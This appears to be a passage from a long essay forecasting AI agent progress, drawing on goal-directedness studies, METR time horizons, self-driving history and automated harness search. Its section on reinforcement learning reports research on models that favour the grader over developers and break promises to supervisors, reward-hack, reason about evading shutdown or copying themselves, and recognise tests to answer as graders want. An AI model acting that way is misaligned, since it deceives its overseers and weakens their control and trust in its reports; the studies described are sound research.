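In one task, Everitt and colleagues had a model build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate the best the model could do, they separately tested skills such as measuring and ran 10,000 simulations of what it would achieve if it used them fully. The score is the model's gain over random choice divided by the gain its skills would allow. For example, if random pairs average 15 cm, the model's skills would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has.

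In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task and three to five blocks, most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results, but not to the level its skills allowed.

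Skill also did not guarantee goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. The models kept roughly the same ranking across tasks, though, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues tested models available in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. A low score may also reflect a competing habit that developers trained into the model, such as keeping answers short.

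The tasks were short, so they don't test Soares's claim about long ones. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) comes closer to testing it. It proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability develop before success at long tasks, and measures them with simple generated tests. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. Soares would predict this, but newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so many unrelated skills would correlate too.

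*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved around a grid towards a goal. Its behaviour held up when the researchers transformed the grid without making it harder, and when the agent had to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals disrupted it. To look for goals inside the model, the researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's activations, and tested for goal-related information before and after the model reasoned. Such tools could eventually show whether a target is held by the model or by the loop.

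If models acquire goals that nobody intended, their mistakes should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by running each model at least 30 times on the same question. They split its error into bias, which repeats across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They call variance's share of the total error "incoherence".

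Suppose two agents each attempt a bug fix that is graded by ten tests. The first always fails the same two tests, so its total error of 0.2 is all bias and its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0. The second fails each test 20% of the time at random. Its total error is also 0.2, but its average score on each test is 0.8 instead of 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16. Its incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.2, or 80%.

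Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, SWE-bench and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error was variance. This also held between long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Larger Qwen models were more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also describe language models before RL as "not optimizers" and say developers must train them to act as optimizers, a view close to Krueger's on where agents come from.

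This measure of bias counts any repeated mistake, including plain ignorance of chemistry, so it doesn't directly measure goals. Unstable results also don't rule out a stable aim, since a burglar might try a different window each night with the same purpose. The finding is still a problem for a strong by-product argument, because these models' errors were least consistent on long tasks, which are supposed to produce steady goals. It is unknown whether this holds for the much stronger agents released since.

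### What reinforcement learning changes

RL is the most likely stage for unplanned goals to arise, since it rewards results and leaves the model to work out how to achieve them. One such goal may be the reward itself. A model that tries to do what its developer intended and a model that tries to score well with the grader behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart.

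Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other swapped these preferences. The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a model that read them in its prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test. They then gave both copies the same coding task, which the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. Any difference in the copies' behavior must come from the belief about the grader.

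Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved during an RL run that trained its abilities but included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

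Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots also followed the coding style the grader supposedly preferred more as RL went on, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved, the effect changed much less during RL. So RL seems to have increased the model's sensitivity to graders specifically. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, additional training to reward-hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

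The best evidence so far for the by-product argument is that OpenAI trained for ability, and a tendency to follow the grader over the developers grew alongside it. One of Soares's critics expected that a system that earns high reward in many settings would come to want reward. The tendency looks more like that than like the arbitrary kind of goal Soares's birth-control analogy suggests. Producing it also took a large, deliberate RL run. The method can't show whether the model treats approval as an end or as a means to something else. Users never got these snapshots, since a released model also goes through safety training. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the earlier snapshot break fewer promises.

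Agents under test in 2026 also coordinated with one another in ways that no one had designed.

RL doesn't increase every worrying tendency, however. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. They gave it 76 prompts that invite a model to reason about evading shutdown, copying itself, hiding its behaviour and similar actions, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response did so. The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. During RL on problems with checkable solutions, it rose to 46.1% at step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

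Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate of such reasoning as rising early in RL and then falling. The evidence for the fall is stronger. Compared with the stage before preference training, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and only three started, and the rate in a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Most of the rise came before RL began. The 46.1% peak is a single snapshot between others at 34.2% and 38.2%, and with 76 prompts each response moves the rate by 1.3 points. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average but on only 55% at the peak.

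The fall fits Ngo's view that agency depends on what the training tasks reward, since avoiding shutdown earns nothing on a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. But the test measures only what a model writes about a scenario, and a model that has learned to track graders may write what it thinks a grader wants. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised a test of reward-seeking and sided with the user because they expected graders to reward that choice. A 7-billion-parameter model probably does this less than o3, but for the strongest models, a low score on such a questionnaire is weak evidence that RL gave them no goals.

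## What the history of software and machine learning says about pace

Nobody can reliably predict from a training plan how capable the resulting agent will be, so forecasters look at how long earlier technologies took to go from a demonstration to a dependable product, and at whether the gains came from many separate fixes or from one idea. These precedents vary. Self-driving cars have taken forty years so far, while DeepMind's Go programs went from first beating a professional player to training without human games in two years.

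### Self-driving cars

Karpathy draws many of his intuitions about agents from his years working on self-driving cars. He told Patel that self-driving demonstrations go back to 1986, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads. In 1995 the university's researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering while they worked the pedals. Around 2014 a friend at Waymo, then Google's self-driving project, took Karpathy around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close.

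One faultless ride is weak evidence. Patel put the human rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. A car that makes a mistake every 100 miles would finish a ten-mile ride without one about 90% of the time. So a passenger couldn't tell from the ride whether the car was nearly finished or made mistakes 4,000 times as often as a person, a gap of more than three and a half nines.

Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in 2018, but large numbers of rides came later. Its paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in early 2026, doubling roughly every six or seven months (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) put the company on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026, but in November the German news agency dpa-AFX still reported only "more than 500,000", from several thousand cars (*Waymo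 stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen*, 2026). Making the service profitable is a further problem, because the cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

The cars seem to be safe on average. Waymo (2026) calculates that in 270 million driverless miles they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about one such crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 for human drivers. This is the company's own analysis, but even a much smaller advantage would be impressive.

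In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The state's vehicle department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

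Waymo had already tried to fix the construction-zone problem earlier in the year, when it recalled the cars for entering such zones at speed. It resumed freeway service in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It issued another recall after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Late in 2025 the company released an update to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

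This fits Karpathy's account quite well. He said that a product runs into "pockets of behavior that need patching" after the demonstration stage. A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still need separate fixes for handling school buses, floods and traffic cones, and some of those fixes don't work the first time.

However, expansion was fairly quick once the cars worked in a few cities. Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Patel suggested that agents are already at that stage because language models have common sense. He added that a car, unlike an agent, has to react at once, which limits the size of its network, and that each extra car costs a lot to make, while another copy of a model costs little to run.

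Karpathy largely accepted both points and said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he thought that software engineering is much broader than driving, which is one job among thousands. Self-driving is probably the best guide to work in which a single failure has serious consequences. If someone can check the results and discard the bad ones, a system as unreliable as the 2014 car may already be worth using.

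### Large software projects

Frederick Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 operating system project in the 1960s, made the classic argument that software has no shortcuts. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he claimed that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

Brooks divided the work into two kinds. Essential work is deciding exactly what the software should do in every situation. Accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting the result to run. If accidental work takes up a share a of the effort, eliminating it entirely speeds up the project by

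1 ÷ (1 − a)

A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least 90%, and Brooks thought that better languages and tools had already brought it well below that. Gwern uses the same arithmetic to derive a limit on a trading system with a human approver. In a 1995 retrospective, Brooks concluded that no silver bullet had appeared.

In agent building, the loop and the RL algorithm look accidental, since both are already short and other teams can copy them. Deciding what counts as good work in a marketing department, and writing a test for it, looks essential. Environment builders report that this part takes many rounds of repair. If the comparison holds, no algorithm will make agents for unfamiliar jobs ten times cheaper to build unless it also takes over that work.

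Brooks did see one large gain in buying finished software instead of writing it, because thousands of customers can then share the cost of the essential work. AI models take this further, because once developers train a skill into a model, every copy has it.

Software managers are also bad at predicting how long the work will take. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average project went 27% over budget, but one in six went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. By analogy, a forecast for capable agents should allow for dates much later than its middle estimate, even if that estimate is early.

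A large amount of work doesn't always take a long time. Brooks estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, and IBM did that work in roughly four calendar years. Barnett and colleagues estimate that general agents might need around 10,000 years of practice, which is only about twice as much.

Brooks's better-known warning is that adding people to a late project makes it later, because they have to coordinate. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, or 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Companies that build RL environments mostly avoid this problem, since a copy of Airbnb doesn't have to work with a copy of Salesforce. AI labs can therefore move faster by hiring more suppliers. The coordination problem partly returns in training, because all the skills have to be combined in one model, which DeepSeek found difficult.

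### Hand-built chess programs and what replaced them

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about twelve years after Feng-hsiung Hsu started designing chess chips as a student at Carnegie Mellon. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them using some 8,000 features that its engineers had specified and grandmasters had helped tune. Those features were useless outside chess.

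DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. After about nine hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. The same algorithm also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi.

DeepMind had similarly dropped human knowledge from its Go programs. The AlphaGo that beat the top player Lee Sedol in March 2016 first trained on about 30 million positions from human games. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used none of them. After three days of training, it beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0.

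Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, described this pattern in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which also draws on examples from speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, outperform the hand-built program by a large margin.

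The evidence on harnesses fits Sutton's lesson, since a plain loop around a newer model now does about as well as an elaborate harness. The lesson's implications for RL environments are less clear. Sutton might approve of them because they supply experience to a general method instead of telling the model how to solve the problem. But a company that keeps building new environments to fix each failure it notices is doing a lot of work by hand.

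The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that Sutton's examples involve more human design than Sutton acknowledges. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because people built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

Later chess programs support both men's views. Stockfish's developers adopted a small neural network for scoring positions in 2020, and by 2023 they had deleted their hand-written scoring rules. But the program's search still contains many hand-tuned rules. Volunteers test each proposed change over thousands of games and keep those that make the program very slightly stronger.

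Chess programs also improved more smoothly than the famous matches suggest. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, examined the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years.

Games suit general methods because their rules already provide a perfect simulator and a perfect grader. AlphaZero could play tens of millions of games without anybody building an environment for each kind of position. An accountant's job has no equivalent set of rules, so how quickly AlphaGo's successors learned games is a poor guide to how quickly agents will learn accounting.

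### Many small tools or a few deep ideas

People who write about AI forecasting call this the question of lumpiness. Progress is lumpy if most of it comes from a few large advances, and smooth if it comes from many small ones.

In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about the pace of AI progress on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expects a capable AI to consist of many tools and much accumulated knowledge. He thinks each innovation will add a little and firms will sell or copy the useful ones, so no single project should suddenly pull far ahead.

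Hanson also asked researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years, and reported in 2012 that a typical answer was 5–10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. That estimate looks poor now that language models have covered much of the distance in several of those subfields at once.

Yudkowsky expects a small number of deep ideas to matter most, and his main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and evolution had just a few million years to change the design. Yet the brain that helped people hunt also let them build rockets, which evolution never selected them to do. A modest change in design therefore seems to have produced a very general ability.

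He took AlphaGo Zero as further support, since DeepMind had made the program stronger by simplifying it. Hanson answered that computer science has long had simple general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that having several of them hasn't brought anyone close to general intelligence.

The development of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. Training on a single simple objective, predicting the next piece of text, produced skill in many fields at once, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the training required trillions of words of human knowledge, and developers then added tens of thousands of practice tasks and many fixes, which is closer to Hanson's picture. Companies also copied the method from one another, so no single project kept it to itself.

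But even when everyone knows which idea works, turning it into a leading product seems to take a couple of years. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay, discussed below, estimated that after OpenAI had shown that chatbots were worth building, Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up and Google more than two years.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, thinks the most important idea is still missing. In *Foom & Doom 1: “Brain in a box in a basement”* (2025), he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models don't use it. He expects research on it to look unimportant until it works, and guesses that once it does anything impressive, 30 person-years of work or fewer could take it to superhuman ability. That is a few hundred times less work than Barnett and colleagues' estimate for practice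 tasks.

If Byrnes is right, the speed of progress on today's agents is weak evidence of when the most capable ones will arrive. His view is also hard to test, because he would expect steady progress on language models until the discovery.

Thane Ruthenis takes a similar position in *A Bear Case* (2025) but makes testable predictions. He expected RL to make models reliable in fixed environments but not outside them, and he did not expect current methods to produce broad agents. He thought a few insights were missing and guessed that they would take 5 to 15 years. He argued that if models had even the beginnings of real agency, even the crudest AutoGPT setup of 2023 would have brought it out.

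The AutoGPT argument assumes that a model either has agency or doesn't. The loops of 2023 couldn't get GPT-4 to revise and finish its work well, but post-training has since made models much better at both. Ruthenis also wrote that software agents break down when a program becomes complex enough, and Karpathy's experience since December 2025 is evidence against that. Epoch AI's workplace test gives Ruthenis more support, since the agents did worst where the task required judgement.

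He made one explicit exception, saying that solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions. By October 2026, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on frontier mathematics that human mathematicians still have to check. This falls short of solving mathematics but is closer to it than his essay led readers to expect.

### How often trends break

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020), it reported on nearly forty trends and found ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, which improved on earlier explosives by thousands of years' worth of progress, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

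The researchers looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, so big jumps are probably rarer than ten in forty. A jump on one measure also doesn't guarantee a dependable product. The Atlantic cable of 1858 failed within weeks, and a lasting one wasn't laid until 1866.

AI has produced few jumps of this size. AI Impacts calculated that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend on the accuracy test it is famous for, although that trend was based on only two earlier years of results. An idea can therefore change a field without causing a large jump in the measure people are tracking.

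In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains why charts of AI progress can stay smooth. He disagrees with people who expect a sudden leap once labs have good RL environments. He argues that AI trends consist of "numerous hard won advances", many of which seem to insiders like a reason to expect faster progress, and that the trend would slow down without them. Better environments had already driven part of the progress of 2024 and 2025, so he sees no reason to expect an additional leap.

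The essay also makes two separate arguments. If labs put more effort into environments, they take it from other work that was nearly as useful, so the net gain is smaller than it looks. If labs have been botching their largest training runs, fixing them would yield at most perhaps a fourfold gain in effective computing power, which he estimates is worth about half a year of progress.

One commenter doubted that efficient-market arguments apply to AI labs that are short of people and of capacity to test ideas. In an efficient market, traders quickly buy up any obvious bargain, but a lab with too few engineers can leave a very good idea untried for a year, and the gain may then arrive all at once.

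Greenblatt also allows for real breaks, and counts perhaps two in the last 20 years or so: deep learning at scale, starting with AlexNet, and generative pretraining, starting with OpenAI's first GPT model. He is unsure whether to count the second. That suggests a rate of about one per decade, though he also finds one per 20 years or one per seven plausible.

If breaks arrive at random at an average of one every T years, the chance of at least one within t years is

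1 − e^(−t/T)

For T = 10 and t = 3, this is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

| Assumed rate of trend breaks | Chance of one within 3 years | Chance of one within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One per 20 years | 14% | 39% |
| One per 10 years | 26% | 63% |
| One per 7 years | 35% | 76% |

The uncertainty is wider than the table shows. Two breaks in 20 years are statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about one every 80 years to one every three, which puts the chance of a break within three years between roughly 4% and 66%. Another historian might also count the breaks differently, since AI Impacts didn't find a large jump at AlexNet. Greenblatt also points out that a break might not be big enough to produce an agent that can do most jobs.

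Forecasters still use such numbers very differently. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Ege Erdil of Mechanize and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a rapid intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

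At one trend break per decade, the chance of a break in the two years before 2029 is about 18%. The base rate therefore can't support Kokotajlo's figure, which must rest chiefly on the expectation that AI will speed up its own development. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects AI to spread like other technologies, but he also allows that something such as recursive self-improvement could interrupt the pattern.

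### Time horizons since 2019

METR's time horizons are the longest consistent series on agents, and they look very much like one of Greenblatt's smooth trends.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
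| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 13 times in under seven years. During that time, the field went from plain text prediction to chatbots and then to agents trained with RL. No single change stands out on the chart, though each seemed enormous to the people who worked on it.

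But the rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are nearer four months. A working month is about 167 hours, slightly under four doublings beyond Opus 4.6's time horizon. Counting from February 2026, agents would reach it in early 2028 at the slowest of the January update's three rates and in January 2027 at the fastest.

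In September 2025, Greenblatt thought the trend implied month-long tasks in about three years. Progress over the next six months was faster than that. Had time horizons doubled every six months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached about seven hours by February 2026, but METR measured about twelve for Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that he was too cautious, although two models are too few to establish a trend and METR corrected its method between the two measurements.

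A commenter on his essay had warned against relying on this trend line. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose values are very noisy, the line covered only about two years at the time. The commenter also thought it measured what people care about less well than other straight-line trends, such as Moore's law and the energy efficiency of solar power. Ruthenis had complained that in METR's clean test setting, the correct solution is the easiest one to take.

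METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't easily show whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

### How much computing goes into trial and error

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies by the share of their research computing budget that went into final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this share is a minority. This suggests that advances in AI don't each come from one good idea that a lab can simply carry out, since most research computing would then go into training the released models.

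| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs | Other R&D computing per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, come from documents they published before going public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computing each model needed, so the percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's percentage falls to about 12% without its video models.

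Most of the remaining money pays for trial and error, such as small experiments and models the company never releases. It also pays for synthetic data, which is closer to production than to exploration. Experiments use their processors less efficiently than a big training run, because they wait for one another and fail more often. They therefore account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the money.

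Even with these corrections, labs seem to spend far more on finding out what works than on putting it into practice. This fits Hanson's and Greenblatt's view better than the idea that someone could build a capable agent in a single well-chosen step.

Companies that follow the leader should be able to skip some of the search. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which it could have used as training data. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. Even if a discovery took the leader a lot of work, a follower that copied it with much less would seem to make sudden progress to anyone watching only the follower.

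### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Patel asked Karpathy why agents would take a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy said his estimate came from intuition, based on about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out. The remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult, and he said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". He used Claude Code and Codex every day and found them impressive, but said they still felt like elementary-school students.

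Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that Andrej Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code himself to about 20% in December 2025, and that by March 2026 he had hardly typed a line since. In the podcast interview behind that report, No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said people now take the agent part for granted. A home assistant he had set up found the speakers on his network and worked out how to play music through them after about three prompts.

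He still hadn't given the assistant access to his email or calendar because he was "a little bit suspicious" of it. Agents sometimes returned work that was totally wrong, and he compared a model to a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at the same time. He suggested that this is because labs improve whatever they can check with RL, while models remain poor at guessing what he intended or knowing when to ask. He said models still tell the same joke about atoms they told three or four years ago. Asked whether skill at code was spreading to everything else, he thought it might be, a little, but not "a satisfying amount".

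The October forecast proved wrong about programming within two months. That matters because he had used programming as his example to argue that mistakes are too serious for quick adoption. The forecast has held up better on the rest of the job. One of his reasons for not hiring an agent was that it doesn't remember what you tell it, and in March he still thought the science of continual learning wasn't fully developed. His long experience with cars may have misled him about programming, where you can run the tests and throw away a bad attempt.

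The change may also have been less sudden than it felt. Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought that AI goes from useless to useful with a different model for each software project. At the commenter's workplace, this happened with a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than a year before the December change that Karpathy described. If projects do differ in this way, steady improvement in models would seem sudden to each team, but at different times.

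In an October 2026 post reported in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy estimated that about 20 million people use leading models for professional work such as programming and mathematics. He wrote that most professionals see only a modest benefit, while a small group with the most advanced systems can finish in weeks what once took experts years, and feels "the curve going vertical".

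## What changes when AI systems do the engineering

People did the engineering in most of the precedents that forecasters use, but AI systems now do part of that work at the companies that build agents. Someone can therefore be right that capable agents need thousands of separate repairs but wrong about how long the repairs will take. If each of 10,000 training environments took one engineer-week to build, a team of 50 would need about four years. A thousand copies of an agent working at the same speed would need ten weeks.

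Nobody has yet shown that AI agents can do all of this engineering, and how much they can take over varies a lot by task. Agents write most of the ordinary code at Anthropic, and automated searches design harnesses that perform about as well as those built by human teams on some tests. Building environments and graders still depends much more on people.

### Ordinary code

Much of the work at an AI company is writing ordinary software, such as the code that runs training and serves models to users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed account of how much of this code a model now writes. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much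 code a day as in 2024.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have given to a person. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists the fixes among jobs that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so they didn't save four years of work.

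Quality is harder to measure. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76%, but a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and internal structure they needed to pursue high-level goals. The team still did deliberate engineering, but on the agents' environment instead of the product's code.

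### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Gwern and Brooks both used a special case of a formula called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of a project go s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. If the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

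| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times faster | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fast, giving it more kinds of work helps more than making it faster. If AI works at ten times human speed, raising its share of the work from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed-up.

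According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic calls its experience a textbook example of this law. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic has since given part of the reviewing to Claude. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

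The formula applies only if the project stays the same. When coding takes less work, people also start projects they would have skipped, like the 800 fixes, so output can rise much more than speed.

### Searching for a better harness

Harness design is a good candidate for automation because a harness is a short program and a benchmark can score it. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, automated the trial and error that engineers normally do by hand:

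1. A program runs a few existing harnesses on a set of tasks. It saves each harness's code, its scores and full transcripts of its runs.
2. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches these files for the causes of failures and writes a few new harnesses.
3. The program throws out any harness that doesn't run, tests the others, and saves their results with the rest.
4. After about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses, the researchers test the best ones. Where the amount of text a harness sends to the model also matters, they keep several that trade accuracy against length.

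The model inside the harness never changes, and a search takes a few hours. *HERO* describes a later use of the method in which GPT-5 designed the variants and the researchers kept the original harness if none beat it.

The transcripts seem to matter most. On text-classification problems, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read the transcripts, but 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries hardly helped. GEPA, a 2025 method that improves prompts using written feedback, scored at most 40.2% on the same problems, compared with 56.7% for Meta-Harness.

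Earlier methods gave the designing model at most about 30,000 tokens of feedback per step, while one test of a harness could produce 10 million tokens of transcripts. In the most demanding search, the agent typically read 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got much better. If so, agents' improved skills made it possible to automate this part of building agents.

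The table shows how the resulting harnesses compare with others on tests the researchers ran after the search:

| Test | Model in the harness | Comparison harness | Harness from automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA), 81.8% (ForgeCode) | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% (Goose) | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% (before the search) | 77.0% |
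| Text classification | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% (ACE) | 48.6% |
| 200 olympiad-level maths problems | Average of five models | 38.1% (best simpler search method) | 38.8% |

The GPT-5.4 result comes from a similar system called AHE, which Zhang and colleagues cite. The others come from Lee and colleagues, who used the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks for both the search and the scoring. They say this is standard practice there, and they checked the new code for leaked answers, but the scores probably still overstate how well the search works. Rerunning a test can also change a score by about two points by chance. People built ForgeCode, the best harness for Opus 4.6, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce its score from the published code.

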